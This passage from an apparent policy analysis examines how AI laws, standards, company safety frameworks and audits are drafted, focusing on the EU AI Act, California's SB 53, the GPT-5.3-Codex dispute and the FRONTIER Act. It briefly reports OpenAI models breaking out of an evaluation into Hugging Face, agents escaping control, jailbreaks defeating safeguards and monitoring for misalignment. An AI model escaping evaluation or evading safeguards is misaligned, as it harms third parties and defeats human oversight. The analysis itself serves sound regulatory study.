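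Suppose a hiring tool recommends 20% of the men who apply and 14% of the women, so that women succeed at 0.7 times the men's rate. Statisticians can specify how to measure this and how many applicants a reliable test needs, but whether 0.7 is acceptable is a legal question. EU equality law has no fixed ratio, and an employer may be able to defend a practice that disadvantages women by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. If JTC 21 allowed any ratio above 0.8, it would replace that case-by-case judgement with a number, but if it set no limit, the standard would give providers little certainty.

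The presumption of conformity with the AI Act does not extend to equality law, so a rejected applicant could still sue the employer. This would limit the harm from a bad choice somewhat, but the presumption would still put the regulator that enforces the Act at a disadvantage.

BEUC, which represents consumer groups across Europe, has proposed a multidisciplinary scrutiny board for standards. The existing checklist covers whether a test is reproducible, but a reproducible test can still permit a ratio that an equality lawyer would find indefensible. A board that included such a lawyer would be more likely to notice the problem, which gives the proposal some support.

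There are also good arguments against the board. The Commission must already assess each standard, and it can recruit rights specialists without creating a new body. Another review would further delay a process that missed its first deadline by more than a year. If the board only reviewed finished drafts, it would also repeat the main weakness of the HAS system, where experts explain what is wrong but leave others to guess how to fix it. The board would probably be more useful if it answered specific questions from the working groups during drafting, such as whether a standard may set a ratio at all.

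### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the work on the standards and that the public could not see who was writing them. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and balance the membership better. The Ombudsman opened the inquiry in September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which asked the Commission how it monitored the process.

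The Commission replied that it held no record of affiliations and that the standards bodies were private organisations with their own rules. Those rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a requirement would exclude companies that make AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge.

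That is a strong argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but not against naming them, since an engineer from a large AI company could stay on the committee and disclose their employer. The Commission also says that publishing the committee's documents could affect the standards bodies' income, but this concern applies to the drafts they hope to sell and hardly at all to a list of members.

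On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests do not bind the Commission, but it normally has to explain a refusal.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. As of early December 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, appears to be the only AI Act standard in the Official Journal. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry stage on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, and lists publication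 for January 2027.

CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work in October 2025. Under the exceptional procedure described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry skips the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. CENELEC's usual procedure already allows a committee to skip the vote, but only after it decides that no technical changes are needed and that any legal objection can be resolved.

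The shortcut could save months, but it could also let flawed wording into the published standard. For example, an equality body might point out during the enquiry that a clause lets providers choose their own test data. If the national bodies approved the draft anyway, the clause would stay in the standard until the committee revised it. The Commission's assessment would then be the last check before companies could rely on the clause. For EN 18286, the vote recorded in June suggests that the national bodies did not use the shortcut after all.

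The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission had not cited any standards by then. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties to leave time for standards and other support. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by other EU laws.

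The extra time may not be enough for every standard. EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 as planned and its citation takes as long, companies will have less than eight months to adapt to it before the first deadline. The duties apply to systems already in use before the deadlines only if their design later changes significantly, so a provider that distrusts the unfinished standards has a reason to launch early.

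Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" if a standard arrives late or fails its assessment. These also give a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any at that stage, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance would come sooner, but following it would not give a company the presumption of conformity.

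## Duties that refer to technical documents: company frameworks, codes of practice and audit criteria

Some AI laws give legal force to documents that no official has to approve, unlike harmonised standards, which European officials compare with the law before they can have legal effect. These AI laws require a company to write a document on a given subject and follow it, and the company's own technical and policy staff supply the content.

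California's SB 53 uses this technique for safety frameworks. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, assesses risk thresholds and applies mitigations. Legislators did not choose the thresholds or mitigations, so they did not have to define, for example, a dangerous level of hacking ability. A company can also revise its framework faster than legislators can amend a statute.

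A developer may now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaching sentences that its staff wrote as internal guidance. The Act lets certain employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for disclosing catastrophic risks, but it gives private parties no right to sue over a breach of the developer's framework. A watchdog group that finds a violation can only publicise it or complain to the state.

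### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" level in cybersecurity for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

For each level, the framework's main table describes an ability, the risk it creates and the safeguards the company should have. The safeguards for High cybersecurity include protection against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), which the framework requires "for large-scale internal deployment". Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without this protection.

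OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, concedes that the framework's wording is "ambiguous". The company says it meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, but it had no robust test for it and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

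OpenAI reviewed its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it also admits in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards that its framework requires. This admission could matter more in court, because if the duty applied, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had complied.

| Passage in the framework | Whom it helps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
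| Safeguards column: protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | Midas Project | It sets a condition about scale and none about autonomy |
| Risk column: "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI | It describes the risk from a misaligned model as one that needs autonomy |
| Selection process: staff first identify plausible ways the harm could happen | OpenAI | A company needs no safeguard against something that cannot happen |
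| List of claims that can show adequate safeguards, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | Mostly the Midas Project | It treats low autonomy as something to prove in a report |
| Entry on long-range autonomy: a "misalignment" report if a model is High in any field | Unclear | High ability may be enough, or the model may also need autonomy |

A court would probably start with the safeguards column. It limits the duty to large-scale deployment and could have included autonomy as a second limit, but does not. The judges in the American crane case reasoned similarly when they compared the committee's "should" with its other rules.

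OpenAI would reply that the column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard depends on the risk beside it. The only risk in that row involving a misaligned model requires long-range autonomy. The word "guidelines" also supports OpenAI's case a little, although the entries beneath it begin with "Require".

On a third reading, which fits more of the text, OpenAI may have had to write a report on misalignment safeguards but could have met the requirement by proving in that report that the model lacked autonomy. The framework lists low autonomy among the claims that can satisfy the duty, which would be unnecessary if low autonomy cancelled the duty. On this reading, the weakness of OpenAI's tests would count against it.

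The judge could also ask how informed readers understood the text before the dispute. In April 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but added "probably". That summary helps the Midas Project's case, though the "probably" suggests that the text was ambiguous. After the release, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

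If the ambiguity remained, the result could depend on which body of law the court drew on. In contract cases, courts often resolve doubt against the party that wrote the words, which would hurt OpenAI. In penalty cases, such as *Diamond Roofing*, they resolve it in favour of the party facing the penalty, which would help the company. The penalty approach protects people from rules they could not have understood, and a company that wrote the rule itself has a weaker claim to that protection. Internal drafts from 2025 could settle the meaning if they showed whether anyone had discussed an autonomy condition at the time.

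OpenAI would have at least two other defences. The framework's duties apply to systems that "reach" the High threshold, and OpenAI never determined that GPT-5.3-Codex had High ability, only that it could not rule this out. The state could answer that OpenAI had announced it was activating the associated safeguards.

The other defence is that the Preparedness Framework may not be the document that is binding under SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as the company's framework under the Californian law, and the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that sometimes go beyond legal requirements. It is unclear whether the newer document already applied in February. Nolan reported that month that OpenAI's commitments were legally binding, but in July described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. A statute could prevent this uncertainty by requiring each company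 to register one dated document as its legal framework.

OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by editing its framework before the release. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Adding one clause about autonomy would have removed the basis for the accusation without changing any safeguard. In this respect, the law requires companies to keep their frameworks up to date more than to meet any particular level of safety.

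### After February

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation in February. The argument over autonomy returned in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*

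The break-in also raised a new question about the framework's wording. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the "Critical" level. One way for a model to reach that level is to find previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. Johnston thought the models had probably reached it on a plain reading, but accepted that "all" was open to dispute, because a flaw giving deep control of an operating system might be more severe than those the models used.

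The instruction to halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This wording is a weakness because, read alone, it would let the company resume work once it had written the safeguards down. Calvin took it to mean that OpenAI must put the safeguards in place, and other passages in OpenAI's framework support his reading by requiring safeguards during development.

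In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). For a later model, Astra, OpenAI described monitoring all agentic uses, including training and evaluation, with alerts that let security staff interrupt dangerous activity. This goes well beyond February's after-the-fact review.

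California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of testing dangerous models without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

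These older laws let the state argue about unsafe conduct and misleading statements without first establishing what a framework required, but they may yield smaller penalties. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if a court counted every misleading statement or affected user separately. The state also wants a court order to change OpenAI's conduct, which may matter more than the penalties.

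### Why a thin framework is safer for the company

The Midas Project could check OpenAI's conduct against its framework because the framework attached a named safeguard to a named level. Bullock gives xAI as an example of the opposite approach, writing that it complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. The Attorney General would find it hard to prove that a company had departed from a general description.

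xAI did once publish a precise promise. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, explains that its August 2025 framework barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a programming model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to programming models. SB 53 was not yet in force. A later model came in at 49%, just inside the limit. Outsiders could criticise both releases only because xAI had published a number, and the company's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to publish another.

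Open-ended triggers offer similar protection. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its earlier evaluations still applied, then that it had run additional ones. The increase looks material, but a lawyer for Google could argue that one benchmark does not measure performance as a whole.

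A company can also keep its detailed commitments in a voluntary document that the law does not cover. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's separate compliance framework is much thinner than its voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them. OpenAI's two documents differ in a similar way. The Preparedness Framework requires specified kinds of safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, while OpenAI's legal framework commits the company to "appropriate safety mitigations" and describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory. The legal framework does commit OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

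Companies also have some reasons to publish more. Customers and insurers may prefer a company that explains its precautions, and a company that publishes almost nothing may invite stricter legislation. xAI published a brief framework despite these pressures.

Minimum-content rules could help. Bullock notes that the Great American AI Act draft would have let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act is stronger, as it requires an Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. New York's RAISE Act gives a state financial regulator some power to make rules, but Bullock doubts that the regulator could use it with the same rigour.

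A rule that every framework must "address cyber risk" would change little. A better rule could require each framework to state, for each listed risk, a specific test, the result that triggers action, the action and a deadline. The agency could let companies choose the triggering results, so it could write the rule before researchers agree on the right thresholds. A company could still choose a threshold that none of its models was likely to reach, but it would have to publish and defend that choice.

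Firm triggers also affect how companies measure their models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The same pressure would exist in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where a finding of low autonomy meant the company did not have to apply a set of safeguards. Minimum-content rules therefore need an independent check on the measurements. Without one, they may improve the text of company frameworks but make the evidence less reliable.

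### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a shared document that sits between the law and each company's framework. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Before then, independent chairs had led four working groups, and roughly a thousand participants had been able to comment.

Three of the groups worked on safety. Their chairs were Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist; Matthias Samwald, who researches AI in medicine; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver and the law professor Alexander Peukert chaired the fourth group, on transparency and copyright. Peukert had the clearest legal qualifications of the chairs, and he worked on copyright, where the code had to fit a large body of existing law, while the safety groups were defining ideas that had almost no legal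 history.

The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Some of its duties are open-ended, but others set fixed periods that an official can check against a calendar. A company must send a first report within two days of learning that its model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It must also give the Commission's AI Office its framework within five business days of confirming it, and keep records for at least ten years.

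The central duties are less definite. The company must decide whether its model's systemic risk is "acceptable", leave an "appropriate" safety margin, and use evaluations that are at least "state of the art". It writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the code requires them to include measurable levels of risk, usually defined by what a model can do. The AI Office can also read the unredacted framework and question it. SB 53 gives California no comparable process for improving a weak framework.

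Signing the code also affects enforcement. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information. When it sets a fine, it must take account of a company's commitments under the code. But signing also gives officials more commitments to check.

Meta refused to sign the code. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The open-ended terms in the safety and security chapter give the complaint about uncertainty some basis. But Meta is still bound by the Act, whose duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is less specific than anything in the chapter, so refusing to sign did not make its legal position more certain. It did free Meta from the code's fixed deadlines and detailed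 reports. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. The code therefore operated through meetings and requests rather than penalties in its first year, and the EU courts have had almost no time to interpret it.

### What an auditor would have to decide

An auditor could have examined the GPT-5.3-Codex question before the release if the law had required an audit and specified what to compare. An audit of an AI company can be a compliance audit, which checks whether the company followed its own framework, or an adequacy assessment, which evaluates whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

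Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is a term of art for rules that the profession has written and revised over decades for planning audits, gathering evidence and reporting doubts. Frontier AI has few equivalent rules. A court could draw general principles such as independence and sufficient evidence from the accounting rules, but those rules don't specify how many attempts to break a model's safeguards are enough.

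Accountants have a second set of standards, which govern what companies report. Gallagher notes that the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes these under a federal regulator's supervision, so companies do not write the rules against which auditors check them. Under SB 53 and similar laws, AI companies write those rules themselves, and if the rules are undemanding, even an excellent audit can only confirm that the company followed them.

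The FRONTIER Act avoids the accounting term by referring to generally accepted auditing "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", but these are no better established. Its compliance audit is more useful because the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, list material deviations and explain the reasons for them. OpenAI's reading of its safeguards column would probably have appeared in such a report. However, the first audit is due up to a year after enactment and later ones are annual, so a report might arrive many months after a disputed release.

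For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act adds an adequacy assessment by a licensed verification organisation. The bill's test of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" applies in this assessment, and the assessor must weigh a model's benefits against its risks by the probability and size of each.

Suppose two assessors examine a model that should produce $20 billion in benefits. The first estimates a one-in-1,000 chance that it will contribute to an attack that kills a million people, which is an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. At $10 million per life, a round figure close to those US agencies use, the expected loss is $10 billion. That is less than the benefits, so the model passes. The second assessor puts the chance at three in 1,000, so the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody has data that could show which estimate is right.

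They could also disagree about the benefits. If rival models already provide most of the same value, the model may add only $2 billion, and it would then fail even on the first assessor's estimate of the risk. The bill does not specify which comparison to use. Under a literal reading, a company could make a dangerous model acceptable by finding more profitable uses for it, without reducing the danger.

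The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex shows how the disagreement could arise in practice. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI, hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get a model to give prohibited help, and found six that worked completely against one of the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, reasoning mainly that jailbreaks would be hard to find and that its monitoring could detect people who used them.

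One competent auditor could accept that reasoning because the company relied on several layers of protection, while another could reject it because an institute with skilled staff needed so little time. They would probably agree on factual questions, such as how many jailbreaks the testers found and whether OpenAI had run the cybersecurity tests it described, but disagree on words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptable".

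Bullock predicts competition to offer the least bothersome audit, and that competition would make this disagreement more serious. If competent assessors can reach different answers, a developer can choose a lenient assessor without asking anyone to be dishonest. Each applicant for a FRONTIER licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, so a developer might be able to see how assessors differ before hiring one.

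The bill has several protections against this. Companies cannot make payment for a compliance audit depend on its result. The government must license the verification organisations, set minimum requirements for their assessments and check their independence from the industry. It must also provide for revoking an assessor's licence if models the assessor approved turn out not to meet the acceptable level, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. The threat of revocation discourages lenient assessments, though it may encourage assessors to list every imaginable weakness to protect themselves. The minimum requirements could reduce the disagreement further by fixing the value of a life, the baseline for benefits and the treatment of uncertain estimates.

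### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argues against replacing vague duties with detailed rules too early. It recommends that regulators begin mainly with high-level principles, such as a duty to keep frontier models safe and secure. Regulators would closely supervise how developers apply these principles, and would write more specific rules as knowledge and practice improve.

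Their argument depends on how little anyone yet knows about good safety practice. A detailed rule gives companies certainty, but if it requires the wrong test, they will spend money passing that test and may neglect better ones. A rule requiring the test for DNA fragments that Anthropic plans to drop would have been an example. A principle lets a company replace a poor test at once, and makes it harder to comply with the letter of a requirement while defeating its purpose.

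Dean Ball, an AI policy commentator whom Gallagher cites, defends SB 53 on the grounds that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but argues that if companies write their own rules, they will converge on the weakest ones. She prefers a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways to achieve them. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations come close to this, but the Act's test, which weighs benefit against risk, does not settle what the outcome should be.

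Regulators also need more expertise to apply principles than to apply rules. An inspector can enforce a deadline without understanding AI, but needs considerable expertise to judge whether a developer's evaluations are state of the art. SB 53 gives California neither an agency to supervise frameworks closely nor the power to turn good practice into binding rules. A state that adopts principles without these may be left with vague duties indefinitely. Common practice could also become a low standard if regulators copied whatever most companies were willing to do.

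Penalizing a company for breaching a principle also invites the objections about fair notice described earlier. A legislature could answer them by matching the remedy to the precision of the duty. It could allow fines from the start for failing to run a promised test, report its result or keep the records. For a broad principle such as adequate safeguards, the agency could first issue an order explaining what was wrong and setting a date to correct it, and seek a fine only if the company disobeyed. Each published order would show other companies what the principle required, and an agency that had issued the same order several times would have the basis for a rule.

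## Safeguards: joint drafting, review and testing of definitions

Drafters can fix a faulty definition in an afternoon while it is still a draft, but fixing it after it becomes law may take years, as it did with OSHA's "should" rules. Review by a lawyer, an engineer or a hostile reader therefore saves the most work when it happens before the vote.

### Who holds the pen

For many technical texts, experts write the whole document and lawyers review it at the end. For British government bills, officials explain in writing what they want, and a professional drafter writes the text. In embedded drafting, a legally trained drafter joins the technical group from its first meeting. Nobody has measured these three approaches side by side, so the table sets out what one would expect from each.

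| Arrangement | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Time | Risk to technical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End review | Missing duty-holders and penalties, broken references | Words that look clear to a lawyer but have several technical meanings | Few lawyer-days, but long delays if the text goes back | High if lawyers reword the text alone |
| Written instructions | Gaps and contradictions in the policy, as well as faults of form | Whatever the experts took for granted and left out | Weeks of questions and redrafts | Moderate, if the experts check the text itself |
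| Embedded drafting | Unstated assumptions, and duties that nobody could prove | Assumptions the drafter has come to share | Most lawyer-days, fewest late returns | Lowest, if engineers approve each change |

A rule might require a developer to assess "the model" before release. Engineers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may keep adjusting the one they plan to sell. A lawyer reviewing the finished rule will ask who counts as a developer and what happens if nobody does the assessment, but "the model" will seem clear. A drafter working from instructions will notice the ambiguity only if the instructions mention checkpoints, whereas one who has attended the meetings has heard the engineers argue about which checkpoint they tested and can ask whether customers will get the same one.

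Joint drafting takes more of the lawyers' time than a review at the end. Suppose 12 experts meet for two days a month over ten months. A reviewer might need 5 days at the end, while a drafter who attends every meeting and writes between them might need 40. If the reviewer sends the text back and the experts hold an extra two-day meeting, that takes 24 expert-days. Preventing two such meetings would save more time than the drafter's additional 35 days. A group writing a two-page guideline probably won't save that much, but a group writing a standard that will carry fines may well.

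An embedded drafter gradually adopts the group's understanding of its terms, and after ten months reads "release" the way everyone else in the room does. A lawyer who has attended no meetings should therefore still read the final text as opposing counsel would, and should be free to suggest wording, which the EU's HAS consultants are not allowed to do.

### What research on drafting offices has found

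The UK Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* describes how government bills are drafted. Policy officials decide what they want, their department's lawyers turn it into instructions, and the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel drafts the bill. The instructions should explain the existing law, the problem and the intended change in ordinary prose, which makes it harder to hide that something is undecided. For example, an official can write a clause requiring "adequate testing" without knowing what the testing should achieve, but may discover that nobody has decided this when they have to explain it.

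Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman asked 137 US congressional staff with drafting duties 171 questions and published the results in 2013 and 2014 as *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*. Respondents said that committee staff settled the policy and legislative counsel wrote much of the text.

Few of the staff drafted with judges' habits in mind. More than half said that drafters rarely or never use dictionaries, though judges often consult them to settle the meaning of a word. Courts also presume that no word in a statute is redundant, yet staff said they sometimes repeated themselves on purpose. *Chevron*, the source of courts' deference to agencies, was among the things respondents knew best, and 82% knew the case by name. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so this knowledge is now out of date.

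The FRONTIER Act refers to "evading control" in one definition and "loss of control" in another. A court may presume that Congress meant different things by the two phrases, even if the staff who wrote them meant the same thing.

Christopher Walker studied how agencies with expertise in a subject help congressional staff draft legislation on it. In his survey of 128 officials who draft rules at nine federal departments and agencies, 78% said their agency always or often took part in the technical drafting of the statutes it administers. His later study, *Legislating in the Shadows* (2017), found that agencies comment on most bills that directly affect them, usually in confidence. An agency can warn staff that a definition will not work, but it also has an interest in wording that enlarges its own powers. When its advice is confidential, outsiders cannot see which kind it gave.

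The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is the natural source of such help for AI. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes CAISI as short of resources and talent, and mentions the recent departure of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Congress may therefore have to look elsewhere for engineers.

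All these findings come from what drafters said about their own work. Neither Gluck and Bressman nor Walker tested whether professionally drafted provisions survive in court more often than others.

### From discussion draft to introduced bill

A public discussion draft lets outsiders look for faults that its drafters are too familiar with the text to notice. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page Great American AI Act draft on 4 June 2026 and invited comments by email. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors divided it. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July.

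The clearest repair concerned companies without revenue. Under the draft, a developer had no obligations, however large its models, unless it had earned at least $50 million in the previous year. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an analysis by the Canary Institute for AI Policy, identified Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory led by Ilya Sutskever, as the obvious beneficiary. The company had raised over $3 billion and had no revenue, so it could have trained a model past the compute threshold without telling anyone.

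The introduced bill applies its basic duties to any developer that crosses the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. The loophole is only partly closed, because a laboratory without revenue still escapes the heavier duties. Even Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, seems to have misread the new tiers. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office, he describes coverage as tied to "substantial AI research and development investments", which is true only of the heavier duties.

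It is hard to tell how much of the repair came from public comment. The Canary analysis discusses news from 21 July, and the U.S. House text without the revenue test is time-stamped the next morning, so the sponsors had almost certainly found the loophole already or heard about it from someone else. Trahan's office credits seven weeks of stakeholder feedback, but the comments went to a private inbox, so outsiders can't match comments to changes.

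The Canary Institute's other corrections address both slips and structural faults. The draft raised the top fine for mail and wire fraud from $1 million to $2 million but capped the fine for fraud committed with AI at $1 million, so using AI would have halved the maximum fine. The draft also cited an executive order that the government had rescinded in January 2025. A separate Obernolte bill, which the House Science Committee approved 29–0, would have rewritten the same section of federal law as the draft, so whichever bill passed later would have amended the wrong text.

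A more serious omission was an inseverability clause, which voids linked parts of a law if a court strikes down one of them. Without one, courts usually keep whatever survives a challenge. If a judge struck down the federal disclosure duties on the compelled speech grounds xAI is arguing against California, the ban on state laws would remain, and developers would face neither federal nor state duties. A one-sentence clause could prevent this, but the introduced bill still lacks one.

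Engineering expertise was most needed to correct how the draft identified models. The draft required a developer to assess a model and publish a report, but specified the model only by details such as its release date, languages and intended use. A developer could assess one checkpoint and sell another, and the required records would not reveal the swap. The Canary Institute proposed registering a digital fingerprint of the assessed weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and having the auditor confirm that it matches the version customers use.

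Two careful readers disagreed about the draft's protection for whistleblowers. The Canary Institute praised it because it covered the whole industry, no contract could waive it, and an employer had to disprove retaliation once the employee had shown a link. Bullock, a lawyer, called it a serious defect because it protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, whom state laws already protected, but not those who reported a grave danger that broke no law.

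Both descriptions are accurate, because Canary looked at who was protected and Bullock looked at what those people could disclose. A draft needs readers who check each of these points.

Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix the problem Bullock raised, but the introduced bill dropped the section instead. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers now have no way to report violations of the new rules.

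The June draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, instead gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post created only by one line in the definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill has no section establishing the office, no funding and no special hiring power, although its main regulations are due within 180 days. The same commentary found that a list of required findings ends in "and", which may mean that someone deleted an item.

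*What They're Saying*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office, collects reactions to the new bill. Most are predictably favourable, but the reservations are more informative. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, wanted clearer auditing provisions and for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Bullock called the bill by far the best of its kind in any jurisdiction but still saw flaws.

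On 19 November Trahan outlined a further revision. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), it would create an Office of AI Security, keep stronger state laws and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That last power would answer Bullock's complaint that a developer could ignore its auditor. But the outline came without bill text, so reviewers cannot check whether the wording would have the intended effect.

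### Testing a definition on cases

Public comment depends on who happens to read a draft. A committee can test the draft more systematically by applying it to a fixed set of cases, starting with past incidents.

Joint review and testing of definitions could catch gaps like those in the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The break-in began inside an evaluation and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it.

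The government could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once it reached Hugging Face's servers, and that the other model involved was already on sale. But it should not need those arguments to apply the bill to the incident that preceded it. One reader could have found the problem in an hour by checking the incident against the definitions.

The bank should also hold invented cases that existing texts handle badly, such as the hospital attack directed by a gang, or the laboratory whose parent company owns its shares directly. In their comments on the California working group's draft, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest that a threshold should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear to the companies it binds and stay accurate as technology changes. These four qualities can help a committee choose more cases. To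 test for circumvention, it could add a developer that trains a small model on a large one's output. To test whether a threshold will last, it could rerun every case assuming that training needs a quarter of today's compute.

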